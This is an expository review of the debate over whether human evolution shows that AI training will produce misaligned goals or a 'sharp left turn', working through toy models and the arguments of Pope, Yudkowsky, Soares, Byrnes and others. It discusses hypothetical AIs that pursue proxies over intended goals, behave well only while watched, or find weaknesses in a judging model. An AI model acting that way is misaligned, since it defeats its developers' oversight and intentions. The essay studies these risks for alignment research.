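The funnel might also explain part of human general intelligence. A general method for finding good actions takes less space than a separate instinct for every situation, so a small genome favours the general method. In a related result, Hamidi and colleagues found that the connections their small "genome" network produced were far more compressed than directly trained ones. If the genome's small size were the main reason for a shared core of capability, there would be less reason to expect varied training to lead to such a core in AI.

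However, there is another pressure toward general skills, and it requires no genome. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated it with a toy model. An outer process has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It faces N tasks that need completely different solutions. It can spend f(x) bits on building a system that applies x bits of search of its own to whichever task it meets, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then receives

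(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a system that does 10 bits of its own search on each task takes 500 of them. With 10 tasks, each task gets 100 bits without the searcher and 60 with it. With 1,000 tasks, each gets 1 bit without the searcher and 10.5 with it. Real tasks overlap, so the numbers mean little, but the formula applies to gradient descent as much as to selection. As training becomes more varied, building a general searcher becomes more worthwhile.

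Yudkowsky himself had said in the 2023 interview that the bottleneck gave natural selection an advantage because it led to simpler solutions. Pope replied that gradient descent already has a strong bias toward simplicity, and that he had no firm expectation about which process would win a direct comparison. The work by Hamidi and colleagues suggests that adding a bottleneck can make solutions simpler still, at least in small networks. In 2025 and 2026, writers discussed whether the lack of a bottleneck makes goals harder to set.

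### How often and how precisely training corrects behavior

Natural selection responds to a mistake only when it costs someone descendants. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, drew up a list of reasons why gradient descent gives much finer control, four of which concern the two processes themselves:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The genome, which affects values very indirectly | Weights, which affect behavior much more directly |
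| Kind of change | Replaces one gene variant with another | Moves each weight by any small amount |
| Shortest wait for feedback | One generation | One episode, such as a single attempt at a task |
| How it combines lessons | Inefficiently, through sex | By combining gradients from many episodes in one system |

The rest of the list concerns what developers can do. They can change the data, rewards and methods when they notice a problem. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, though they cannot train heavily against that text without making it less faithful, and one day they may be able to read the network's internal workings. They can also train a model against other AIs that try to trick it. Our ancestors faced many animals that tried to kill them but none that tried to trick them out of having children, and Kwa thought this was why the fear of death is so much more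 robust than the desire for descendants.

Suppose, he wrote, that some AIs turn out to murder people, though without ending the world. Developers could add a large set of situations in which an AI should not murder anyone and train on those. An animal breeder with the same problem would wait dozens of generations for helpful mutations to spread. Those mutations would work through the architecture of the brain, so they would be more likely to do other damage, and they would compete with any mutations for intelligence that the breeder also wanted. (*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* takes the more favourable view that training resembles breeding, because both let people choose the environment.)

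Frequent correction mainly weakens the premise that many safety properties will fail together. Yudkowsky supported that premise in *AGI ruin* by arguing that modern technology arrived too fast for natural selection to respond. Developers who can retrain a model within days have a better chance of responding in time, if they notice the problem and still control the model.

More precise correction weakens a different premise, that training corrects false beliefs but leaves unintended goals alone. If developers can keep finding situations in which a goal leads to bad behavior, gradient descent can keep changing the weights responsible. It is precise about behavior, however, and only indirectly about goals. Hubinger and colleagues wrote the relation as

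θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the behavior they produce, and O_base for the developers' measure of success. E is the average over the training cases, and θ* is the set of weights that scores highest. Any objective of the system's own helps produce π_θ but doesn't appear in the quantity that training maximizes.

Their example is a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The developers reward light. A system that wants light and a system that wants to press buttons will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score. The ten-second delay contains a clue, since the reward comes with the light and not with the press, but the two systems still behave identically, so control over every weight does not break the tie.

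Developers can break it by unplugging the lamp and seeing which system keeps pressing. This works for any case that is safe to stage. The 2022 argument started from the premise that the most important cases are not safe to stage, and better control over weights does not refute that premise. Kwa said it was unclear how far his list would solve the problem, and he did not think the advantages were decisive. When a reader objected that tighter feedback does not make a crude process more precise, Kwa answered that the main benefit comes from noticing new problems and adapting to them. He thought developers could keep up with problems growing at a wide range of rates, including many that would have been too fast for evolution.

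### Whether the system has the concept of the intended goal

Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which Pope thinks is nearly enough to explain why people don't pursue it. They couldn't value something they had no concept of, so selection could not favour brains that valued it. He compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when one can only shape the fuselage before takeoff and doesn't know where the airport is. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values while gradient descent is still changing its weights.

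Soares had earlier concluded from people's lasting indifference to genetic fitness that new understanding does not bring new motives, while Pope concluded only that the understanding came too late for selection to act on it. The human case can't show which of them is right, because selection has had only a few generations to act on people who know what a gene is.

Large language models probably learn a fairly detailed concept of what people want by training on human writing, before developers start rewarding them for desirable outputs. This weakens the 2022 argument's claim that nothing pulls a system toward the goal its designers intended. The goal may still be a free parameter, as Soares said, but training could much more easily produce a goal that refers to a concept the network already has than one that requires building a new concept from nothing.

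Pope agreed with Yudkowsky that training a network on a measure almost never makes the network want to maximize that measure. He wrote that a language model predicts text without wanting to, just as water runs downhill without wanting to and never digs a lakebed deeper in order to sink further. But Pope expected a system to do more of the kind of thing it was rewarded for, while Yudkowsky expected it to acquire goals that would diverge from the intended one as it became more capable.

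Having the right concept also doesn't guarantee that a system will use it as its goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should not stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain avoids the injury without that calculation. Proxies would save this kind of reasoning even for a learner that understood the real goal perfectly and had no genome. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested that gradual training might first produce a system that was good at pursuing proxies, and only later, if at all, one that pursued the intended goal. Pope's argument is strongest for systems that learn what people want before they learn to pursue anything, as language models largely do. It is less reassuring about an agent that starts with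 random weights and learns from rewards alone, because that agent may settle on its proxies before it has any concept of what its designers intended.

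## The first replies: goals can misgeneralize without a genome

To answer Pope, defenders of the comparison could show either that AI training will meet his three conditions or that human motives diverged from genetic fitness for a reason that doesn't require those conditions. Most of those who replied early took the second approach. They argued that people care about food and sex rather than fitness because selection shaped our ancestors in one kind of environment and we now live in another. Any training process can leave a gap like this between the environment in training and the one that follows, whether it works through a genome or directly on a network's weights.

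### Whether the three conditions are necessary

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave Pope's essay first prize in a 2023 contest for writing about AI. The award prompted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, to publish *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that October. He rejected each of Pope's three conditions.

Pope's first condition was that developers deliberately build an obvious inner learner whose training signal leaves out human values. Mowshowitz replied that nobody's intentions affect what the learner does once it exists. GPT-4, for example, arguably has to simulate people who pursue goals in order to predict what they would write, and he asked whether anyone had created those simulations deliberately. He also saw no reason why it matters whether the signal includes human values, since nobody knows how to specify them anyway.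 Pope's second condition was that the inner learner has billions of times more optimizing power than the outer process. Mowshowitz thought it would be enough for the inner learner to be better at whatever matters. The third condition was that the inner learner runs without any supervision, and he answered that supervision that is too weak would suffice.

His example was human culture. Reproduction does act as a check on culture, since a group whose customs leave it with few children tends to stay small, as celibate religious orders did. This check worked better when customs changed slowly. Cultures now change a great deal within one lifetime, and far more people live in cultures that produce few children.

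The point about supervision is his best one, because partial supervision can clearly fail. The point about the training signal seems to rest on a misreading. In an exchange with another critic, Pope explained that he meant whatever signal updates the brain, such as the reward for tasting sugar, not the values a person ends up with. What that signal rewards matters a good deal, because developers who reward a chatbot for true answers will probably get a different chatbot from those who reward it for answers users enjoy.

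Mowshowitz's weaker conditions also explain less. Pope's conditions give reasons why natural selection lost control of human motives. Mowshowitz's requirement that the outer process fail to control the inner one is close to a description of the failure itself, and it leaves open how likely AI developers are to fail in the same way.

Mowshowitz was more persuasive about Pope's claim that ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs. If that is right, he wrote, what a learner comes to value depends heavily on its data, its abilities at the time and its training conditions. AI developers keep changing all of these as they build more capable systems, so he did not see why Pope found this reassuring. Pope could answer that developers choose their data, whereas nobody arranged the modern world to make people care about their genes. But that answer only gives a reason to expect better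 results when developers are careful, whether or not they use gradient descent.

Mowshowitz also questioned Pope's view that AI has no counterpart to the rise of human culture. Pope had allowed that AIs might speed up AI research or gather their own training data. Mowshowitz thought this closely resembled how people worked out how to teach one another and produced teaching material. Many fast copies of an AI that could do a human researcher's job might speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He didn't think it would make much difference if AI took over the work one role at a time. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so a transition that took a few years would still fit the pattern.

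Pope expected developers to study both routes in advance on existing systems. Mowshowitz objected that this assumes results from current systems will hold for much more capable ones, which is the point in dispute. He did accept that the success of alignment techniques on current models is some evidence in their favour, because they could have failed.

### How much evidence one history gives

Mowshowitz then turned to the claim in Pope's title, that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. He asked readers to imagine a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years, with no sudden growth in ability, and people consciously tried to spread their genes. Someone who learned that this had happened would surely become less worried about AI. If that history would have been evidence against a sharp left turn, the actual one has to be evidence for it.

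Pope replied in a comment below the post, and put the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Let H stand for the sharp left turn in human history, and G for the claim that general features of optimization cause such turns. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

P(G | H) = P(H | G) · P(G) / [P(H | G) · P(G) + P(H | not G) · P(not G)]

where P(G | H) is the probability of G once someone has learned H. Both sides take P(H | G) to be about 1. In Pope's reading, Soares thinks that without such general features the human turn would almost certainly not have happened, so P(H | not G) is near 0. Pope thinks the sudden accumulation of culture would have produced the human turn anyway, so he puts P(H | not G) near 1.

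Suppose someone initially thinks G is 20 percent likely. Human history raises this to nearly 100 percent on Soares's numbers and leaves it at 20 percent on Pope's. If they think there is an even chance that humans would have had their sharp left turn without G, the probability of G rises to 33 percent. If they put that chance at 90 percent, it rises to about 22 percent.

So Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong for anyone who isn't certain of Pope's explanation, but Pope can still be right that there is very little evidence. The imagined history also changes both how fast human abilities grew and what people want. Culture may explain the growth in ability almost completely without explaining why people are indifferent to their genetic fitness. Pope explains that indifference separately, for example by noting that our ancestors had no concept of fitness, and readers may find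 these explanations more or less convincing than his account of culture.

Pope added that the same cause can have different effects in two processes. His example is the hypothesis that learners simply do what their rewards train them to do, which he considers closer to the truth than most people on LessWrong believe. This hypothesis predicts that AI systems will be well-behaved, but also that people who grow up with different rewards from their ancestors will behave differently from them. That difference looks like misalignment if people and their ancestors are counted as one system.

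In the same month as Mowshowitz's reply, Soares restated his view in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expected AIs to care about many things that correlated with the training signal "in weird and specific ways," rather than about what developers ask for or train for. He again used food as an example, noting that people like ice cream frozen but not melted.

One commenter couldn't understand why people kept using human evolution as an example, since evolution supplies only the settings for a mind that then learns. Another called this a nitpick. They thought evolution could help someone notice that selecting for a thing need not produce a mind that wants it, and that person could then look directly at AI. But it would be a poor argument to say that AIs must be misaligned with their training because humans are misaligned with evolution. Using evolution only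 to notice the possibility is the most defensible use of the comparison. The argument then has to work without the comparison, on a network whose weights gradient descent adjusts directly.

### A model with two weights

A reader on LessWrong later asked whether Yudkowsky had ever answered the point that evolution, unlike gradient descent, was too weak to adjust every connection in a brain. One person replied that the reader had misunderstood the problem, because evolution failed to align humans in the sense that people in a very unfamiliar environment do not act as if they had evolved there. On this view, alignment depends on how behavior generalizes, not on how finely evolution or gradient descent can control it.

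A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the designers of the greenhouse AI want it to score plants by their health. The model receives two numbers, the plant's health x₁ and the reading of a greenness sensor x₂, both measured relative to an average plant. Its output is

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

The right answer is always x₁, so the designers are hoping for the weights (1, 0), which ignore the sensor. But in every training example, the sensor reading happens to be exactly three times the plant's health. The squared error for one plant is then

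x₁² · (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²

This is zero whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The intended weights (1, 0) satisfy the equation, but so do (0, ⅓), (−2, 1) and infinitely many others.

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. The sensor reading is three times as large, so the error is three times as sensitive to w₂ as to w₁, and w₂ grows three times as fast. Training stops when the weights reach (0.1, 0.3), where the error is zero because 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.

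Then the greenhouse buys a lettuce with red leaves. It is healthy, with x₁ = 1, but the sensor reads −3. The right answer is 1, but the model outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

Gradient descent set both weights directly here, with no genome or inner learner between the training and the behavior, and it removed all the training error. A bottleneck would not have fixed the problem. If a "genome" had room for only one number, which set both weights, training would end at (0.25, 0.25) and the model would give the lettuce −0.5. The result also depends on where training starts. From (0.5, 0.5), for example, gradient descent reaches (0.4, 0.2), a different wrong rule.

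A critic of Pope's essay made the general argument in an exchange with him. Pope had said that evolution is a poor guide to AI training because the parameters it optimizes build a learner, while a network's parameters produce behavior much more directly. The critic agreed that the two would generalize differently but thought this didn't affect the argument, and posted a graph of many smooth curves that pass through the same few data points and spread apart elsewhere. All of the curves fit the data, so which one a learner picks depends on its built-in biases. The critic expected most functions that fit the training data to behave badly in new situations and saw no reason to think neural networks favor the good ones. Training weights directly may affect which of these functions a network favors, but it doesn't rule any of them out.

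The designers can fix this by adding the red lettuce to the training set with its correct score. The weights must then also satisfy w₁ − 3w₂ = 1. Only (1, 0) satisfies both equations, and gradient descent will find it from any starting point.

Such examples may have to be fairly common to correct the model quickly, though. Suppose every plant has x₁ = 1, and one in a hundred is a red lettuce. The weights still end up at (1, 0), but gradient descent corrects the model's reliance on the sensor about 280 times more slowly than it fits the green plants. Developers who stop training when the average error looks small may stop before that reliance is corrected.

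*Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends more varied training for large models, which should help alongside other methods but won't solve alignment alone. According to the post, little work has tested this directly. The post doesn't address the possibility that a system develops its own objective and searches for ways to achieve it.

Red lettuce is easy to add to training data, but other cases, such as holding real power over a country, can't be included because nobody can safely stage them. Soares compares an AI with a man named Bob, whom a country is considering making its dictator. His neighbours could first let him play dictator of their town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that they were watching and could still throw him out, which is very different from commanding an army.

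### Why the example doesn't separate goals from skills

The two-weight model shows that direct control of the weights does not determine which goal a model learns, but it doesn't show that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A skill can also depend on a misleading feature. If the model's output were a forecast of next week's growth, the red lettuce would make the forecast wrong, and that would be a failure of skill rather than of goals.

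The difference appears only when the model goes on learning. When the model is used as a forecaster, it predicts −0.8 for a healthy red lettuce (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −3), observes 1, and can learn from the error. If its scores serve as preferences instead, they can be wrong without being corrected this way. Suppose an AI uses the score to choose between that lettuce and an average plant with a slightly high sensor reading (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1). The lettuce scores −0.8 and the average plant scores 0.3, so the AI keeps the average plant. The designers would have kept the lettuce, but the AI got the plant it rated higher and has no reason to change its ratings.

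This repeats the third premise of the 2022 argument, that mistaken beliefs cause errors but mistaken goals may not. It depends on a learner that keeps correcting its beliefs in situations where its designers no longer correct its goals. Agents trained on simple games have stayed competent in new levels while pursuing the wrong goal, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that outcome.

The LessWrong reply gave one reason to expect goal misgeneralization in practice. Its author was answering the hope that moderately superhuman AIs could help people solve alignment before any sharp left turn. The author argued that models superhuman only at predicting text would not be good enough for this. An AI that could do original science would be, but it would meet situations so unlike its training that any misgeneralized goal would probably have shown itself already. This depends on what goals are like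 in such a system. The author thought that Pope saw goals as more tied to context, and that this difference explained much of their disagreement.

### Yudkowsky on training that matches use

Yudkowsky had accepted part of this in a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, published in January 2023. Alexander asked about an AI trained to play the building game Minecraft and rewarded for achievements such as finding diamonds. Would it pursue those achievements single-mindedly, or develop a jumble of drives for food, tools and so on, as humans did?

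Yudkowsky's answer began with a specialized system like the ones that had mastered Go and StarCraft. Such a system might have odd blind spots, and a clever opponent could probably find positions it badly misjudged. But as long as it played in the conditions it had trained in, any flaw that would show up in use would also have shown up in training, where gradient descent could remove it. He compared this to watching humans who were still hunter-gatherers after living that way, with human intelligence, for a million years instead of fifty thousand.

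He extended the point to a general AI, which he said developers could possibly train to do what they intended if four conditions held. Its actions in training must not be able to kill anyone or break the larger system. The environment where people use it must behave exactly like the one where it trained. The measure of success must include everything its designers want, and its intelligence must not exceed the human level. He said alignment is a problem because no known task that would protect the world from other AIs meets these conditions.

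So Yudkowsky accepts that an outer process can sometimes shape an inner one, and his position does not depend on the genome. His concerns are distribution shift, the limits on what developers can measure, and how much damage the system can do before they correct it. His disagreement with Pope is therefore narrower than it looks, since both would expect training to work on the red lettuce. They disagree about how many of the situations that matter resemble the lettuce rather than Bob's army.

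### Davis's dialogue

In June 2024 the blogger Zack Davis published *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, Doomimir and Simplicia. Doomimir is sure that current methods cannot align advanced AI, and he cites human evolution as evidence. Simplicia makes a face at the audience because she had been hoping for evidence about AI.

Doomimir defends the choice by arguing that human evolution is the only known case in which an outer search produced a general intelligence. Natural selection and gradient descent differ, but he thinks the differences don't affect the lesson. Parental love used to track genetic fitness fairly closely. The link is weaker in industrial societies, where parents have more ways to help their children that don't help spread their genes. If people could one day move their minds onto computers, they would probably leave their DNA behind, and the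 link would be gone.

Simplicia answers that engineers routinely train systems to do a particular thing and get that thing. Researchers trained a network on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, and found that it had really learned an algorithm for modular addition. Doomimir accepts this result but not the general claim. The shortest program that does such sums correctly for every number up to 10¹⁰⁰ would probably also work for larger numbers, but that depends on the particular examples, tests and search method, and other combinations turn out worse. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate one another's larvae rather than limiting their own breeding. Choosing the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

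Simplicia agrees with all of this. She never thought that a reward automatically becomes a goal. She thinks people can learn to predict what a given kind of training will produce and choose the training accordingly. She argues that the breeders were surprised because they had not thought carefully about what they were selecting for. A careful description of human evolution would say that selection favoured people who found mates, hunted, made allies and avoided disease, and people do care about those things.

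She also thinks AI developers have a better training tool than natural selection. Selection depends only on how many copies of a gene survive, which doesn't reveal which behavior was responsible. Developers can grade as many separate outputs as they like, and a language model learns from billions of examples of which word comes next. When they later train it with rewards, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. The penalty becomes enormous for outputs the original would almost never have produced, which discourages strange ways of earning reward. She grants that the rewards would be more dangerous if the model's main abilities came from them rather than from imitating human text. Since 2024 developers have relied much more on such rewards to teach models to reason through long problems, so this part of her argument applies to less of current practice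 than it did.

The two-weight model only partly supports Simplicia's position. Feedback on a billion green plants would determine the model's scores for green plants but still leave it wrong about the red lettuce. Dense feedback helps only when it covers cases where the intended goal and its proxies lead to different scores.

Doomimir's last argument about evolution is that good behavior in training proves little, because our ancestors would also have seemed to be spreading their genes well. Simplicia replies that aliens who watched those ancestors closely could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. This is one of the better points in the dialogue, because if observers can tell in advance which proxies a process will instil, developers can plan for them. Doomimir says that sane aliens could make the same kind of prediction about chatbots, and that the chatbots'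 real concerns would be things humans have no words for. He gives no reason for the second claim.

Their disagreement turns out to be about how exact the result has to be. Doomimir supposes that a future in which people survive requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which a random choice would do about once in 10³⁰ tries. Current research might contribute a few bits. He compares the effort to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays by training a simple text generator on the surviving ones. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if the reconstructed plays were only approximately right. Davis doesn't declare a winner, and the figure of 100 bits is an assumption, but Simplicia's question is a good one. The model that scored the lettuce at −0.8 was useless for red plants and perfect for green ones, and how bad that is depends on how many red plants there are and what happens to them.

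### Whether selection is a kind of gradient descent

Some defenders of the comparison have argued that natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically related. Biology offers some support for this. In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how the average traits of a population change in one generation:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ lists the average value of each trait, such as leg length and arm length, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages. W̄ is the population's average fitness, and ∇ ln W̄ is the gradient of its logarithm, with one slope for each trait. G is the genetic covariance matrix, which records how much inherited variation each trait has and how much the same genes affect several traits.

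If longer legs improve fitness with a slope of 0.1, arm length has no effect on fitness, and each trait has a genetic variance of 1 with a covariance of 0.8 between them, then average leg length rises by 0.1. Average arm length also rises, by 0.08, because of the covariance. Gradient descent has the same form, except that the learning rate α replaces G and the step goes down the slope of the error instead of up the slope of fitness. The evolutionary equation assumes, among other things, that traits follow a bell-shaped distribution and that a body's fitness doesn't depend on which other bodies are common.

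Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, made a similar claim in the comments on Soares's post, based on a proof he had written. His simplest model has one parent at a time, whose genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers. A small random mutation δ, equally likely in every direction, produces a rival. The rival replaces the parent with a probability that starts at one half when the two are equally fit and rises with its advantage. For small mutations, the advantage is about δ·∇f, where f is the fitness score, so the average step is

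E[δ · (½ + c · δ·∇f)] = cσ² ∇f

where c measures how strongly selection responds to an advantage and σ is the standard deviation of a mutation in each direction. The term with ½ disappears because opposite mutations cancel out. What remains points straight up the slope of fitness.

For example, suppose the genome is one number, the slope 2, and each mutation is equally likely to add or subtract 0.01. A typical selection rule might give the better mutant a 50.5 percent chance of replacing its parent and the worse one 49.5 percent. The average step is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.505 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.495 = 0.00005. Selection has almost no effect on any single step, but its average effect is always in the same direction. Whitelam and colleagues proved something close to this for random changes to a network's weights.

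The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist thought "equivalence" was the wrong word. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method in machine learning, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and its noise comes from the choice of batch. If two weights always respond to examples together, the noise moves them together, whereas Sourbut's mutations would move them independently. The critic also pointed out that any method that tests nearby points and treats all directions alike will tend to follow the gradient, since nothing else in the problem favors a direction. If following the gradient were enough for equivalence, nearly all simple search methods would be equivalent to each other.

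They also disagreed about speciation. A real population spreads out, and the critic expected it to split into groups that follow different slopes. Sourbut's second model had a large population, but he assumed that all its members keep mixing their genes, which rules out separate species. He considered speciation irrelevant to the comparison and the details of the noise unimportant, though he agreed that he had not shown the noise to be the same. He acknowledged that the models omit, among other things, fitness that depends on the rest of the population, learning within a lifetime and the accumulation of culture.

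The last two things omitted matter most here, because Pope thinks the human sharp left turn came from them. Sourbut himself wrote that the things natural selection shapes are more like the settings, rewards and lesson plans of a learning system than like a finished mind. Pope didn't need to dispute the mathematics. In his exchange with the critic who posted the curves, he wrote that evolution acting directly on behavior would be roughly a crude form of gradient descent. His objection was about what the parameters do, so a proof about how a search moves through its parameters cannot address it.

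The shared form does support Yudkowsky's narrow point that when two goals score equally well throughout training, the score cannot favor either one in either process. In the greenhouse model, random mutations of the two weights would leave them somewhere on the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, as gradient descent does.

Thomas Kwa has listed further parallels between evolution and machine learning. A model can fit its training set too closely, just as a species can adapt too closely to its niche. Networks lose old skills when they train on new tasks, much as cave animals lose features they no longer use. Training against attacks makes a model more robust but often worse at ordinary tasks, and antibiotic-resistant bacteria similarly tend to lose out to other bacteria when there are no antibiotics. Another commenter replied that people had noticed these resemblances only after the fact, and that the brain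 had inspired far more successful ideas in machine learning than evolution had.

The same commenter gave a reason to doubt that evolution and training find similar solutions. A mutation changes the instructions for a protein, and selection isn't affected by how much computation it would take to work out the consequences. The resulting brain can run millions of steps in sequence if doing so uses little enough energy. Today's networks pass information through a limited number of layers, and training favours circuits with few steps that the data directly suggests. A solution that is simple for a genome may therefore be very complicated for a network, and vice versa. Even if both processes produce goals that rest on proxies, knowing the human proxies is little help in predicting which ones a network will acquire.

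## 2024 to early 2025: a revised analogy and the opposite claim

Yudkowsky and Soares had concluded that capabilities generalize further than alignment. In May 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Eight months later, Byrnes reviewed the whole dispute and tried to work out why each claim appealed to so many people. He agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expected a sharp left turn.

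### Judging and doing

Millidge started from a passing remark in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people will prefer, then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The remark was a conjecture that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge thought the same was true of judgement in general.

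He pointed out that reward models take few resources to build. Developers often make one by adding a small component, sometimes a single layer, to a large model that can already interpret text. Language models also seem to distinguish ethical from unethical acts about as well as people do, because human writing is full of such judgements. A reward model can usually do fine by rating an outcome as bad whenever it is unclear whether the outcome is good, but an agent that has to get something done in an uncertain world has no rule that simple.

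He also drew on the theory of computation, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. It takes a moment to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but longer to find those two factors from 8,051 alone, and the gap grows enormously as the numbers get longer. Millidge sees a similar gap in people. Small children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Adults have trouble deciding what they want and more trouble getting it, but they seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one.

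In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes used himself as an example of this view. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes anyone making one. People can have preferences about things nobody knows how to do yet, so an AI that learned those preferences could apply them to abilities it doesn't have yet. When it was unsure, it could ask someone or hold back.

This is a good reason to expect capable AIs to understand what people want. But Millidge uses "alignment" to mean something close to the ability to judge outcomes, which Soares had distinguished from what an AI pursues. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* makes the same distinction when it says that the main obstacle is not AIs being mistaken about what their supervisors want them to want. According to that post, the bias toward simplicity helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it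 helps "acting aligned".

Millidge accepts part of this. He considers it trivial to make an agent plan for a given set of values if it plans with an explicit model of the world, much as Kosoy had proposed. But he says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that also acts on learned habits, which is a better description of a language model.

He also warns that a judge can have weaknesses that a stronger planner will find. Suppose a judge mistakenly approves one in a thousand harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. A planner that submits ten harmful plans has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least one approved. The chance rises to 63 percent with 1,000 plans and to over 99 percent with 5,000. Caution helps here only if the judge can tell that a plan is unfamiliar.

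Some later experiments tested how far trained values carry over by adding midtraining, a stage between a model's general training and final refinement in which it is trained on specially written documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents about a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then went through identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents covered. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that documents about aligned or misaligned AIs affected a model's behavior in situations close to those in the documents. The effect faded in less similar situations, and on realistic chat and agent tests it made little difference which kind of document had been used. These results suggest that the details of training matter a great deal, and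 they don't support a general rule that alignment carries further than capabilities, or the opposite rule.

Millidge also cited the struggles of AI agents as evidence that doing is harder than judging. Agents have become much better at long tasks since 2024, so this evidence is now weaker.

### Ev and her humans

Byrnes accepted evolution as proof that a learning process can produce a mind with goals other than the one it was selected for. But he didn't think evolution showed how likely a particular training method is to go wrong. In the comparison he preferred, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, and evolution corresponds at most to an automated search for a few of that code's settings. Because engineers do the rest of the design work, in 2025 he replaced evolution with an engineer in the analogy.

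Ev is an imaginary demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago, when real people already had much the same brains as ours. She wants each of them to have the highest inclusive genetic fitness possible given what everyone else is doing. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, so they can come to understand the world during their lives, and innate drives, which work as rewards for that algorithm. To keep them from getting injured, she installs injury detectors and makes the signal unpleasant. To make them eat fruit, she puts sweetness detectors on the tongue and makes sweetness rewarding, especially when they are hungry.

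Ev tries out groups of humans in Africa and adjusts their design until they behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

| In Ev's story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | The programmers who build AGI |
| Learning within a human lifetime | Training |
| Adults, who never stop learning | Trained AGIs, which also keep learning |
| 100,000 years without Ev | AGIs working things out and acting on them without people's detailed understanding or approval |

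Ev finds that people still like sweet food, eat when they are hungry and enjoy sex. The writer Kaj Sotala had argued in 2023 that human drives still work in this sense. But Ev also finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo, and people who take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. She made humans curious so that they would explore their surroundings, and some now satisfy that curiosity by exploring a video game without leaving the house.

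Ev would also notice that hardly anyone wants genetic fitness for its own sake. If people did, Byrnes writes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Ev already knew this when she left, since nobody in her test groups had heard of genetic fitness. This mismatch did little harm in the test groups, but it mattered much more once people could remake their surroundings.

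Some writers, including Jacob Cannell in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) and Katja Grace (2024), deny that humans are misaligned with evolution at all. Byrnes leaves that dispute open. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on what we decide she wanted. His argument requires only that she would be surprised, and that programmers might be surprised in the same way.

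That makes his story easier to defend, but it also proves less, because many surprises are harmless. Byrnes does see a common direction in many of them. Ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's Africa did. He grants that individuals often resist, and that he doesn't want to take cocaine himself, but he thinks cultures tend to move in this direction as their technology improves. A commenter replied that societies can also reverse course, as ours did with nicotine.

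The same commenter pointed out that people still avoid injury, even though they now have to watch out for cars, and suggested that "don't kill humans" might last just as well because it will get very heavy reinforcement in almost every AI system. This is a serious objection, and the injury example suggests when it would hold. Pain still tracks damage, since a broken leg hurts whether the cause is a car crash or a fall from a tree, while the taste of a soft drink no longer tracks nourishment. An AI's aversion to killing should therefore carry over to new technology if the AI has learned to avoid people's deaths, but if it has learned to avoid actions that look like the violent ones in its training, it might not object to a new kind of harm.

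### Generating, selecting and building

People went from stone tools to fentanyl without further help from Ev. Byrnes attributes this to a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that are true or useful, and build new ideas on those. Natural selection runs a similar loop with genetic variants.

Byrnes's main example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, did something similar, but it relied on a simulator that determined with certainty who had won. In mathematics, software called a proof assistant can check formal proofs with the same certainty.

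People developed mathematics without proof assistants because they have what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Discernment works in any field, including law, business and military strategy, where no software can check who is right. It also improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the answers. Selection can therefore rely on outside evidence, as in evolution, or on discernment, and most human progress uses both.

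Byrnes thinks Pope left out much of this loop. Pope attributed the rise of human abilities to culture, and he expected no similar jump for language models, which already absorb human knowledge in bulk. Byrnes answers that passing ideas on is only part of the process. An AI that only absorbs and recombines ideas needs people to throw out the bad ones and build on the good ones. An AI that could do all of this itself could go far beyond what people know.

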